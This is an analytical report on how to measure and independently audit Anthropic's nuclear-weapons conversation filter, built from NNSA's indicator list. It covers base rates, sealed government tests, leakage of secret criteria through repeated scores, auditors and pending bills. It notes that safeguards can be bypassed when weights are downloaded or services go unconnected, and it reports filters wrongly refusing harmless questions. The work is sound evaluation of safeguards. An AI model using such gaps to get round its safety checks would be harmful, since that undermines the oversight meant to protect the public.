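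It is also unclear whether Microsoft, Meta or xAI has a filter specifically for nuclear weapons. Microsoft and xAI do have agreements with the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names both as partners in the Genesis Mission, along with OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services, but not Meta. The agreements are for scientific research, so they aren't evidence of work on filters, but they could make it easier for a company to ask for the indicator list.

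### Conversations that no filter checks

A filter protects only the traffic that a company sends through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in 2026 that Anthropic's chemical and biological filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The lapse did not involve the nuclear filter, but the same could happen to any safeguard that engineers must connect separately to each service. Accuracy tests would not reveal it, because the problem was not in the filter itself.

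The gap is much larger for models that people can download, because safeguards can be separate from a model's weights. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards the company applies to them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers, and their conversations never pass through the developer's filter. The developer can publish a filter too, but it can't make anyone use it. It also can't review flagged conversations or close an account.

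Developers of downloadable models could still use NNSA's list before release, either to test whether a model gives concerning answers or to decide which documents to leave out of its training data. But removing every document that matches the list would probably also remove a good deal of ordinary reactor physics, because the list has to be broad to be shared safely. If NNSA added an entry a month after release, a company running its own chatbot could retrain its filter, but the developer of a downloadable model couldn't change the copies people already had.

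## Measuring the filter when only the government knows the right answers

The public evidence on how well Anthropic's nuclear filter works consists mostly of three percentages from the company's preliminary testing on synthetic prompts. The filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These are good results, but the test was small and most of its prompts were concerning, whereas most real questions about nuclear subjects are harmless. The test also measured how closely the filter's labels matched NNSA's indicator list, and a filter could match the list perfectly and still miss something the government considers dangerous.

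### What the three percentages imply

The three percentages are enough to work out roughly how many of the prompts were concerning. The filter made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every mistake was a concerning prompt that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and those misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts. If *h* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.052 × *h* = 0.038

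and *h* is about 0.73. Roughly 73% of the prompts were concerning and 27% were benign. Because Anthropic rounded its percentages, the concerning share could be anywhere from about 71% to 75%.

FedScoop reported that Anthropic used more than 300 prompts. If the percentages come from that set, about 81 prompts were benign (27% of 300). For any total between 300 and 335, both percentages fit only if the filter missed exactly 12 prompts. For example, it might have missed 12 of 231 concerning prompts in a set of 316, which would leave 85 benign ones, close to the first estimate. Anthropic's chart of the results also shows that the filter correctly labeled every benign prompt and almost 95% of the concerning ones.

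The accuracy figure depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers of concerning and benign prompts, the same filter would have been 97.4% accurate. A useless filter that flagged everything would have scored 73% on Anthropic's set. Readers therefore learn little from a filter's accuracy unless they also know the mix, and the detection and false positive rates are more useful.

Axios first described the 5.2% as the share of benign conversations that the filter wrongly flagged, then corrected its story to say that it was the share of harmful conversations that the filter labeled benign. The 96.2% accuracy that Anthropic reported confirms the correction. If the filter had been right about 94.8% of both concerning and benign prompts, its overall accuracy would have been 94.8%, whatever the mix.

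### What 81 prompts can rule out

A filter can pass a short test without a false alarm and still make false alarms fairly often. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of benign prompts, the chance that it labels 81 of them correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>81</sup>. That chance is about 44% for a filter that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts and about 5% for one that wrongly flags 3.7%.

Statisticians usually use a 5% threshold, so after 81 correct labels they would be 95% confident that the true false positive rate was below about 3.7%. The 3/*n* rule of thumb for red-teaming, which statisticians call the rule of three, gives the same limit, with *n* as the number of prompts. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which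 is 3.6% for 81 prompts.

The 3.7% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. Anthropic's newer filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused only about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. But ordinary traffic contains few nuclear questions, and a nuclear filter is most likely to make mistakes on those.

Drug companies face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the drug may still cause it, and notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups of patients. Anthropic took its result to suggest that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. If the 81 benign prompts were split evenly among those three kinds, each had only 27, and the limit for each would be about 11%. The test was too small to support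 such a broad conclusion, and the filter later flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

The detection rate is also uncertain, though less so, because the test had more concerning prompts than harmless ones. If the filter missed 12 of 231 concerning prompts, the 95% range for its true detection rate on similar prompts is about 91% to 97%.

Showing that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 benign prompts with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. NNSA's experts can't check that many by hand, but they may not need to. A company can collect thousands of questions from reactor textbooks and medical courses, fields that federal regulations presume to be unclassified, and treat nearly all of them as benign without asking anyone. The false positive rate is therefore much easier for a company to measure than the detection rate, at least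 for questions well away from the secret boundary.

The prompts also have to be independent of each other. If a language model produced 30,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and the filter treated every version of an original alike, the test would be only as informative as one with 100 prompts. The upper limit would then be 3% instead of 0.01%.

### When concerning conversations are rare

Small differences in the false positive rate matter because the filter sees so many harmless conversations. Nobody has published the share of nuclear conversations that are concerning, but if it were, for illustration, one in 1,000, then 100,000 nuclear conversations would include 100 concerning ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A filter with a 94.8% detection rate would catch about 95 of the concerning ones. With a false positive rate of 3.7%, it would also flag about 3,700 harmless ones, and only about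 2.5% of its flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 100 harmless ones, and about 49% of its flags would be correct.

The table gives the filter's precision under other assumptions. The detection rate is 94.8% throughout.

| False positive rate | 1 in 100 concerning | 1 in 1,000 concerning | 1 in 10,000 concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 21% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
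| 0.1% | 91% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 49% |

Anthropic's test could not have shown this problem because 73% of its prompts were concerning. In such a set, a filter with a 3.7% false positive rate would still be right about nearly 99% of its flags.

Psychologists call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can recognize unethical behavior before it happens, accounts for the effect by calculating precision as if 8% of cases were unethical. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that misses exactly 25% can meet that standard with a false positive rate of about 2.8%. If only one case in 1,000 were bad, the same monitor would need a rate of about 0.03%. A false positive rate that is acceptable in a field where bad cases are more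 common could therefore be far too high for nuclear conversations.

Other sensitive subjects have base rates in this range. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users talk to ChatGPT about suicide in a given week, and that another 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers when conversations are this rare. If 0.07% of users had a condition, a detector with a 94.8% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 0.17% of users, more than twice as many. For the same reason, a company can't learn how common concerning nuclear conversations are just by counting flags.

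With a precision of 2.5%, reviewers would look at about 39 harmless conversations for each concerning one. If the filter blocked answers instead of flagging them for review, it would block answers in those 39 harmless conversations too.

### The list and the secret boundary

A larger test of the same kind would narrow these ranges, but it would still measure the filter against the indicator list. NNSA supplied both the list and the example prompts from which Anthropic generated the test. NNSA staff then checked the labels, which added some of the agency's own knowledge, because an expert could object to a label that fit the list but not the classified criteria. However, the experts could only check the prompts in the test, which would not cover a subject missing from both the list and the examples.

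The missing quantity is coverage, the share of content the government considers dangerous that the list describes. Let *c* be coverage, *r* the detection rate on listed content and *d* the detection rate on unlisted content. Then

true detection rate = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *d*

Anthropic's test is evidence about *r*. *d* is probably above zero, because a filter trained on some weapons subjects may recognize related ones, and someone asking about an unlisted subject may still reveal a troubling purpose. As an invented example, suppose *r* is 94.8% and *d* is 20%. If the list covers 90% of dangerous content, the true detection rate is 0.9 × 94.8% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 87%. If it covers 50%, the true rate is about 57%, but the filter would have scored 94.8% on the published test in either case.

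Coverage is a particular concern here because NNSA had to leave out anything it could not describe without revealing a secret. Those omissions could include some of the most dangerous content, whereas topics forgotten at random would mostly be minor. Broad entries reduce the risk of missing dangerous content but cause more false alarms.

Only the government can estimate *c*, because this requires comparing the list with a fuller account of what is dangerous, and part of that account is classified. The comparison wouldn't require running a filter. A team of cleared experts, preferably not the people who wrote the list, could choose 200 dangerous items at random from their own records and check whether the list describes each one. If it described 130, coverage would be about 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 72%. The experts would also need to decide whether to weight some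 items more heavily than others. A list that omits one of 20 topics has 95% coverage if every topic counts equally, but much less if topics are weighted by importance and the missing one is what a weapons program would need most.

Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap in its knowledge of biological weapons. It wrote in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had a limited understanding of who might misuse the model and which abilities would help them, partly because of "information access restrictions".

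Even a perfect true detection rate wouldn't show that the filter prevents any harm. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Heidy Khlaaf, who has raised doubts about Claude's access to nuclear secrets, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". That argument is about what the model can do, so measuring the filter can't settle it.

### A sealed test

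The government could measure the filter's true detection rate without telling the company what is missing from the list. In a sealed test, officials write secret examples and keep them in a classified facility. The company sends in its filter, the officials run it on the examples, and only a summary score leaves the facility.

The experts would write the examples from the classified criteria, so the set could include content that the list omits. It could also include conversations that sound alarming but that the experts know are harmless, which a company can't reliably write for itself. Officials would need to report the false positive rate as well as the detection rate.

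Comparing the sealed score with the company's own results would show whether the problem is in the list or in the filter. If the filter catches 95% of examples written from the list but only 60% of the sealed ones, the list probably needs work that only NNSA can do, and retraining the filter on the same list won't help much. If the filter does badly on both sets, the company could start with its own engineering.

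AI companies already accept tests they can't see. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has public questions and a semi-private set that its owner, the ARC Foundation, uses to score models. After publishing the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic corrected it to disclose that it had trained the model on the public test questions as well as the public training ones. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test with semi-private scores that the foundation had reported. A company can't accidentally train on questions it doesn't have, which is a good reason to seal a test even when nothing in it is classified.

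The closest nuclear precedent is NNSA's testing of Claude itself, after which the agency shared only high-level metrics and guidance. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has publicly described a sealed test of the filter. A small filter that reads only text would be fairly easy to move into a facility, but a probe would need the main model there too. The test could run on NNSA's new cloud for Secret/Restricted Data if the agency allowed commercial software there. It is uncertain whether the agency would do this for Anthropic after the president's February 2026 order.

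The people who write a sealed test may overlook a subject, particularly one that only a newer model can help with. The score also has a margin of error. If the test had 250 concerning examples and the filter caught 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be about 75% to 85%.

### How much a score gives away

The information in a test result can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. If a company writes 500 prompts and the government labels each one concerning or benign, the company could learn up to 500 bits about where the boundary runs. If the government returns only the number of prompts the filter labeled correctly, there are 501 possible results, from 0 to 500, and the company learns at most log<sub>2</sub> 501, or about 9 bits.

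These are upper limits, and most results would reveal less. A company that expected a score of about 450 learns little from hearing 452. But the number of bits is a poor guide to how sensitive the information is. Whether resting time affects the bakery's bread is a yes-or-no question, and the bakery still keeps the answer Confidential.

Repeated tests can reveal more about the secret criteria, because someone can compare the scores. In the bakery's version, an inspector holds 500 secret test messages, and an engineer's filter labels 445 of them correctly. The engineer then submits a copy that is identical except that it never flags anything about resting dough, and the score drops to 434. The engineer now knows that at least 11 of the concerning messages are about resting dough, even though the inspector disclosed only the two totals.

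A company with no interest in extracting secrets could do much the same thing by accident while trying to improve its filter. It could also end up with an inflated score. If it submitted 20 versions that each had a true accuracy of 80%, and their mistakes on the 500 examples varied independently, the best would score about 83% by luck. The company might then release that version and sincerely describe it as an improvement.

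The simplest defenses are to return less detail and allow fewer tests. This table shows the most a company could learn from tests on 500 examples. The first row is for tests that use new prompts each time.

| What the government returns | One test | Ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| A label for each prompt | 500 bits | 5,000 bits |
| The total score | 9 bits | 90 bits |
| The score to the nearest 10% | 3.5 bits | 35 bits |
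| Pass or fail | 1 bit | 10 bits |

Rounding to the nearest 10% would have protected the bakery, since 445 and 434 out of 500 both round to 90%. But it would also turn scores of 84% and 86% into 80% and 90%, so a company could easily mistake a trivial change for a large one. The company could just as easily miss a real improvement from 86% to 94%, which also both round to 90%.

Limiting the number of tests avoids that problem. Two exact scores a year would reveal at most 18 bits, and a company would have good reason to test only versions it meant to release. The limit would need to cover the whole industry, since companies tested on the same examples could pool their scores to learn more. Officials could also replace some of the examples between tests. Comparing scores would then reveal less about any one example, but experts would have to write new ones, and a change in the score might be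 due to the new examples instead of the filter.

Testing twice a year, with scores rounded to the nearest 5%, seems a reasonable compromise for a filter that changes slowly. The scores would reveal at most about 9 bits a year, and the company would still find out if its filter was missing a large share of dangerous content.

### What a company can check alone

A company without access to a sealed test can still find many of its filter's mistakes. It can start by running the filter on large sets of harmless questions, which reveals false alarms without secret labels. For nuclear subjects, these would include reactor physics coursework, patients' questions about radiation treatment, and questions about treaties and current events.

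Results on other subjects show that a filter's measured error rate depends on the questions used to test it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a filter called HERALD on seven sets of benign prompts, using four different language models as its base. On average, the filter wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of the prompts. It made no mistakes on school mathematics or code, but it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of a set of everyday instructions. An AI company that tested its nuclear filter only on physics problems might likewise find no errors and miss that the filter flags people who are worried about the news. If one conversation in 1,000 were concerning and the filter detected 94.8% of those, only about 8% of its flags would be correct, even at HERALD's best average false-positive rate of 1.1%.

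The same sets can be used to compare versions of a filter. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch. A company could track a nuclear filter's false positives in a similar way, as long as it kept the questions out of the training data. But a filter that never flagged anything would pass every set of harmless questions, so these sets can't measure detection.

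In a rewording test, the company rewrites a prompt in different styles or languages without changing its meaning and checks that the filter's label stays the same. If the filter flags nine versions of a question and passes the tenth, at least one label is wrong, and engineers can find this weakness without knowing which label is correct. But a filter that has never been trained on a dangerous subject may pass all ten versions, so consistent labels don't show that the filter works.

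A company can also roughly estimate how well its filter catches unlisted content by leaving out part of the list during training. If the list has 20 entries, engineers can train a filter on 19, test it on examples from the one they left out, and repeat this for each entry. If these filters caught 40% of the left-out examples on average, the company could use 40% as a first estimate of *d*. With 50% coverage, the true detection rate would then be about 67%, compared with 57% in the earlier example. The estimate is probably too high, because entries that NNSA was willing to share may resemble each other more than they resemble the ones it withheld. This method also can't be used to estimate *c*.

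The labels may be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a filter that flagged some prompts labeled safe in standard tests. Its developers reviewed those prompts, found many of the labels debatable, and concluded that the filter's actual false positive rate was lower than measured. They may be right, but reexamining only the false alarms can lower the measured rate and never raise it. A fairer method is to have a second person label a random sample of all the prompts without seeing the first label or the filter's.

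Blind labels can show which list entries are unclear. If two reviewers keep disagreeing about conversations that match one entry, the company can ask NNSA to reword it. High agreement is less informative than it sounds. If each reviewer calls 90% of conversations benign, they would agree 82% of the time even if they labeled at random, so 90% agreement is only modestly better than chance. And since both reviewers work from the same list, they are likely to give the same wrong label to a dangerous conversation that the list doesn't cover.

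To look for misses in real use, staff could read a random sample of conversations that the filter did not flag. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used this approach on discussions among programmers that a language model had labeled toxic or non-toxic. After an automatic check picked out the labels most likely to be wrong, reviewers read 5,000 of the remaining 122,883 conversations. Of the 4,800 labeled non-toxic, four were toxic, a rate of 0.083%. With so few errors, the 95% range was wide, from 0.023% to 0.213%.

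The GitHub paper calls the 0.083% a false-negative rate, but it is the share of conversations labeled non-toxic that were actually toxic. The share of toxic conversations that the model missed could be much higher if toxic conversations were rare. Confusing the two would make a nuclear filter look far better than it was. With one concerning nuclear conversation in every 1,000, a filter could miss half of them, and they would still make up only about 0.05% of the conversations it passed.

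A random sample would also have to be very large. At the same base rate, a filter with a 94.8% detection rate would miss about one concerning conversation for every 19,000 it passed. Staff would have to read a huge number of private conversations to find a few misses, and they would recognize only the kinds of danger they had been told about.

User appeals cost much less and come from the people who know what they were trying to do. They are a good way to find mistakes nobody thought to test for, such as repeatedly refusing a museum curator's questions about an exhibit. They can't supply a false positive rate, because many people will give up or rephrase instead of complaining. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises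 against using the rate of such reports to classify how common a side effect is. Users also can't appeal a flag they don't know about, and nobody appeals when the filter lets a dangerous answer through.

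## Letting outsiders check the filter

NNSA and Anthropic built and tested the nuclear filter together, and they have not published enough for anyone else to repeat the tests. An auditor with the indicator list, the filter and some labeled prompts could check whether the filter follows the list, but only someone with a clearance could check whether the list reflects the government's classified criteria.

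Several kinds of institution could do part of this work. They differ in what they can see, whom they answer to and how much they can tell the public.

| Who checks | What they can see | Whom they answer to | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons experts at national laboratories | Classified criteria and secret test examples | NNSA | Whatever NNSA releases |
| Federally funded research centers | Whatever their government sponsor shares | The sponsor | A summary, if the sponsor agrees |
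| Inspectors general | Their own agency's records | The agency head and Congress | Often a public report or summary |
| Congressional committees | Briefings, and records they request or subpoena | Voters | Hearings, letters and reports |
| Private auditors with some cleared staff | The company's systems, and any secrets the government lets them read | The company that pays them | Whatever the company publishes |
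| Researchers with ordinary accounts | The chatbot's replies | Their employers and readers | Everything they find |

### A second team of weapons experts

Experts at the national laboratories know the most about what is dangerous. Some of them may also have helped write the list, and people are bad at noticing their own omissions. NNSA could reduce this problem by asking one laboratory to check another's list. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, already review each other's weapons assessments.

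A second team could also estimate the list's coverage of dangerous content. Suppose the list has 40 topics, and experts who haven't seen it write down 30 topics that worry them. If 24 of those 30 are on the list, the list covers about 24/30, or 80%, of the worrying topics, and there are about 40/0.8, or 50, in total. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

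With only 30 topics, the 95% range for coverage is wide, from about 63% to 90%. The estimate is probably also too high, because experts who trained at the same laboratories tend to worry about the same subjects. Still, the percentage doesn't identify any of the missing topics, so NNSA could probably publish it. But the laboratories work for NNSA, which would decide whether anyone else saw the result.

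### The executive order on cyber benchmarks

The closest current parallel is in cybersecurity. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It requires federal agencies to develop classified benchmarks for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

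Much like Anthropic's engineers, developers in this arrangement can't read the standard officials use to judge their work. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes benchmarks "against which industry may assess their models". This suggests that companies could run the tests themselves, but the order doesn't guarantee that.

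Secrets are easier to protect in the cyber arrangement than in a nuclear filter because officials give one yes-or-no answer about a whole model, while a filter produces a result for every conversation it checks. The order also concerns what a model can do, not whether a safeguard works, so an agency could comply fully without learning anything about a developer's filters.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu criticized the order for concentrating authority in the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). On Liu's reading, the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake.

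Under the order, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA director) and the Department of Homeland Security develop the benchmarks and the threshold together. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials, which could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. Liu's criticism mostly holds under either reading, because the director helps write the benchmarks and has the last word on at least one decision that depends on them. The officials the director must consult also all work for the same administration.

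The criticism applies even more strongly to the nuclear filter. NNSA wrote the indicator list, and its staff also checked how the filter labeled the test prompts that Anthropic generated. If NNSA's experts overlooked a subject when they wrote the list, no later step required anyone else to look for it.

Liu proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Universities and nonprofits run many of these centers under long-term agreements with a government sponsor. Liu's examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Cleared agencies would still make the final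 decision, as they do when they authorize commercial cloud services for government use.

This would make the assessors independent of the developers but not of the government. A center may worry about its next contract if it tells its sponsor that the sponsor's standard is poor. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three NNSA weapons laboratories, are themselves federally funded research centers sponsored by NNSA, so adopting Liu's proposal for nuclear filters might not bring in anyone new. A center sponsored by the Defense Department would be more independent of NNSA, but its staff would need access to Restricted Data and would probably know less about weapon design. The best arrangement may be for such a center to design and run the check, with help from experts at a laboratory that had no part in the list.

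Liu acknowledged that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considered this manageable because the centers already have contracts and facilities. The delay matters most for a new model, which the government may have for only 30 days. A nuclear filter can change more slowly than the models it protects, so assessors could check it once or twice a year without delaying a release.

Liu didn't ask the government to publish the benchmarks, and there are good reasons to keep them secret. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worry American officials most. In the nuclear case, officials also can't publish Restricted Data without first declassifying it.

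These reasons don't justify secrecy about who may take part. Liu also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to publish the qualifications for a "trusted partner", a term the order leaves undefined. NNSA could similarly publish what a company must do to receive the indicator list, and what training and clearances someone needs to check it, without revealing any entries.

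### Inspectors general and Congress

Inspectors general audit and investigate federal agencies from the inside. The Department of Energy's inspector general covers NNSA, has a legal right to the department's records, and reports to both Congress and the Secretary of Energy. The office employs auditors and investigators, not weapon designers, so it would need expert help to judge the list's entries.

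An inspector general's office could answer procedural questions more easily. Auditors could find out who approved the list for sharing, when NNSA last revised it, and whether the agency has tested any Claude model since the president's February 2026 order. A public report could include many of these facts because they are dates and decisions. The office's independence is limited because the president can remove an inspector general, which is a serious weakness when the questions concern a company that the president has ordered agencies to stop using.

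A congressional committee can ask broader questions, such as whether the filter justifies the experts' time. Members of Congress don't need clearances to receive classified briefings, though their staff do. In its 1980 report on the *Progressive* case, a House committee publicly criticized the government's handling of nuclear secrets without publishing the secrets. Committees can also request an audit from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and often publishes unclassified versions of its classified reports. But members have many other duties, and few will study a filter's error rates unless something has gone wrong.

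### Private auditors and the White House accord

Private auditors will soon have more of this kind of work. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted much of the text. Each company promised to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work.

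The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They have no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could go a long time without a completed audit and still be keeping its promise.

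The accord probably does not cover nuclear filters. The controls must monitor the models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The word "like" leaves room for nuclear weapons, but nothing requires a company to include them. A nuclear filter also looks for dangerous conversations, which is not quite the same as monitoring a model's capabilities. However, the auditor's duties include "detection", which a company could reasonably read as covering filters.

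The December statement gives less support to this reading. The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This describes models breaking into computers, not people asking for help with weapons.

Even if Anthropic asked its auditor to include the nuclear filter, under the accord, the auditor would assess only whether the controls were "operating as intended", and a filter that perfectly follows an incomplete list would meet that standard.

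Even without a clearance, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic had trained the current filter on the current list, recalculate the published error rates, and check the filter's logs to see whether each of the company's services was connected. Checking the logs might have caught the eleven-month lapse in Anthropic's chemical and biological filters much sooner.

Auditors with clearances could check the filter more thoroughly if NNSA let them read the criteria. But if they found that the filter misses an important subject, they might be unable to name it in a report to the company. They could give the details only to NNSA, which would have to find a way to describe the problem in an unclassified list entry.

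The company also pays the auditor, which can make a favorable report weaker evidence that the filter is good. Suppose an outsider thinks a filter is equally likely to be good or bad. If a strict auditor passes 90% of good filters and 20% of bad ones, a pass should raise the outsider's confidence that the filter is good from 50% to about 82%. If an auditor anxious to keep the client passes 95% of good filters and 70% of bad ones, a pass should raise it only to about 58%.

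The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal system that would rely on a new industry of private assessors. It suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent. That is a good argument for most tests of AI models, but it is less convincing for the nuclear filter, because a government assessor would be checking the government's own list.

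### Government evaluators in the pending bills

Members of Congress have proposed both government and private assessors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals pending in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations.

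The original FRONTIER Act in July already included independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The idea has some support in the industry (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). In September, Schiff called a more intrusive approach, independent monitors inside the companies, one of the most promising suggestions (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

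A government evaluator inside a company could combine knowledge now divided between the company and NNSA. With the right clearance and access to the criteria, the evaluator could read a flagged conversation and tell whether it was dangerous. But this would put a government employee close to users' private conversations, which Anthropic used synthetic prompts to avoid. Congress could restrict the evaluator to test prompts, or to flagged conversations with the users' names removed. Using only test prompts would protect privacy better, but the evaluator would learn nothing about real use.

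All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which has no authority over Restricted Data. Its evaluators would therefore depend on the Department of Energy for clearances and nuclear expertise. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it became law early in 2027, evaluators might not start work until the second half of 2028.

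### What anyone with an account can test

Researchers with ordinary accounts can measure how often a chatbot wrongly refuses lawful questions. They can take questions from reactor textbooks, patient leaflets and museum guides, staying within the areas that federal regulations presume to be unclassified. Because the questions are harmless, researchers can publish all of them so that anyone can repeat the test. They would be wise to hold some back at first, in case a company trains its filter on the published ones.

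Harmless science questions are especially worth checking, because Anthropic's best probe often flagged them. But a person using a chatbot sees only a refusal, which might come from the nuclear filter, another filter or the model's own training.

Researchers can use pairs of similar questions to narrow down why a chatbot refuses. One question in a pair might ask how heat passes between the water loops of a power reactor, and the other might ask the same about a heat exchanger in a dairy. If the chatbot refuses many more of the reactor questions, the nuclear subject is probably the reason. The researchers still wouldn't know whether the filter or the model had refused.

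Researchers can also use the same questions to compare companies. Suppose they put 1,000 harmless nuclear questions to two chatbots and find 15 that one refused and the other answered. The first chatbot refused 12 of these and the second refused three. If the two were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so the first is probably stricter. It is not necessarily the worse product, because the second may have no nuclear filter at all. Ranking companies only by wrongful refusals would reward those that didn't try to block anything.

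This kind of test can't detect a filter that flags conversations without blocking them. Anthropic's announcement describes monitoring, so a researcher might receive 1,000 ordinary answers and never learn that the filter had flagged 50 of the conversations. The test also reveals less about a blocking filter that checks only a random 5% of conversations, because it would check only about 50 out of 1,000 separate conversations. If there were no refusals, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false positive rate at about 6%, rather than the 0.3% that would apply if it had checked all 1,000.

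A company could solve both problems by giving researchers special accounts where the filter checks every conversation and displays its decisions. It would need to restrict those accounts to a fixed set of harmless questions, since someone with unlimited access could work out much of the indicator list.

People without clearances can't safely or legally confirm that a filter catches dangerous content. They don't know which questions to ask and can't judge the answers, and sharing an answer that contained Restricted Data might be a crime. The company also couldn't easily tell a researcher from someone seeking a weapon, and publishing a weakness would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. Testing the filter with prompts that merely sound alarming avoids most of these risks but proves little, because a dangerous request may sound dull.

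Researchers could test the filtering system with a harmless substitute for the classified criteria. Antivirus companies have long used a harmless file that their programs treat as a virus, so customers can check that the software is running. An AI company could similarly train its filter to catch questions about an invented subject, such as the secret recipe of a bakery that doesn't exist, and publish the rules for that subject. If the company also reported which test conversations the filter had flagged, researchers could measure its detection rate on the invented subject and check that every service was connected to the filter. They would learn how well the company turns written rules into a working filter, but not whether NNSA's list is complete.

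### A specimen assurance statement

An AI company and the government could combine several of these checks in a short public statement. They should publish it on fixed dates with the same entries each time, because omitting an entry after a bad result would hint at that result. Publishing a poor detection rate would also reveal that the filter was weak, so they could wait 60 days to give engineers some time to improve it. They would need to delay good results by the same amount so that the delay didn't reveal which results were bad.

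Readers would still have to trust that the company was running the version it had tested, unless cryptographic proofs could confirm that. They would also need to know who paid for the checks.

The statement below is invented. It includes scores from a sealed test. Officials have rounded those scores to the nearest 5%, and the ranges allow for both rounding and chance.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
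| Filter | Example AI nuclear filter, version 3.2 |
| Where it runs | All conversations on our website and app, but not on models that customers run on their own computers |
| What it does | Flags conversations for review and does not block answers |
| Dates | We finished testing on March 12, 2027, and published this statement on May 11, 2027 |
| Public test | The filter flagged 24 of 30,000 harmless questions, or 0.08% (95% range: 0.05% to 0.12%) |
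| Sealed test, concerning conversations | The filter flagged about 80% of 250 examples (range: 72% to 87%) |
| Sealed test, harmless conversations that sound alarming | The filter flagged about 10% of 250 examples (range: 5% to 17%) |
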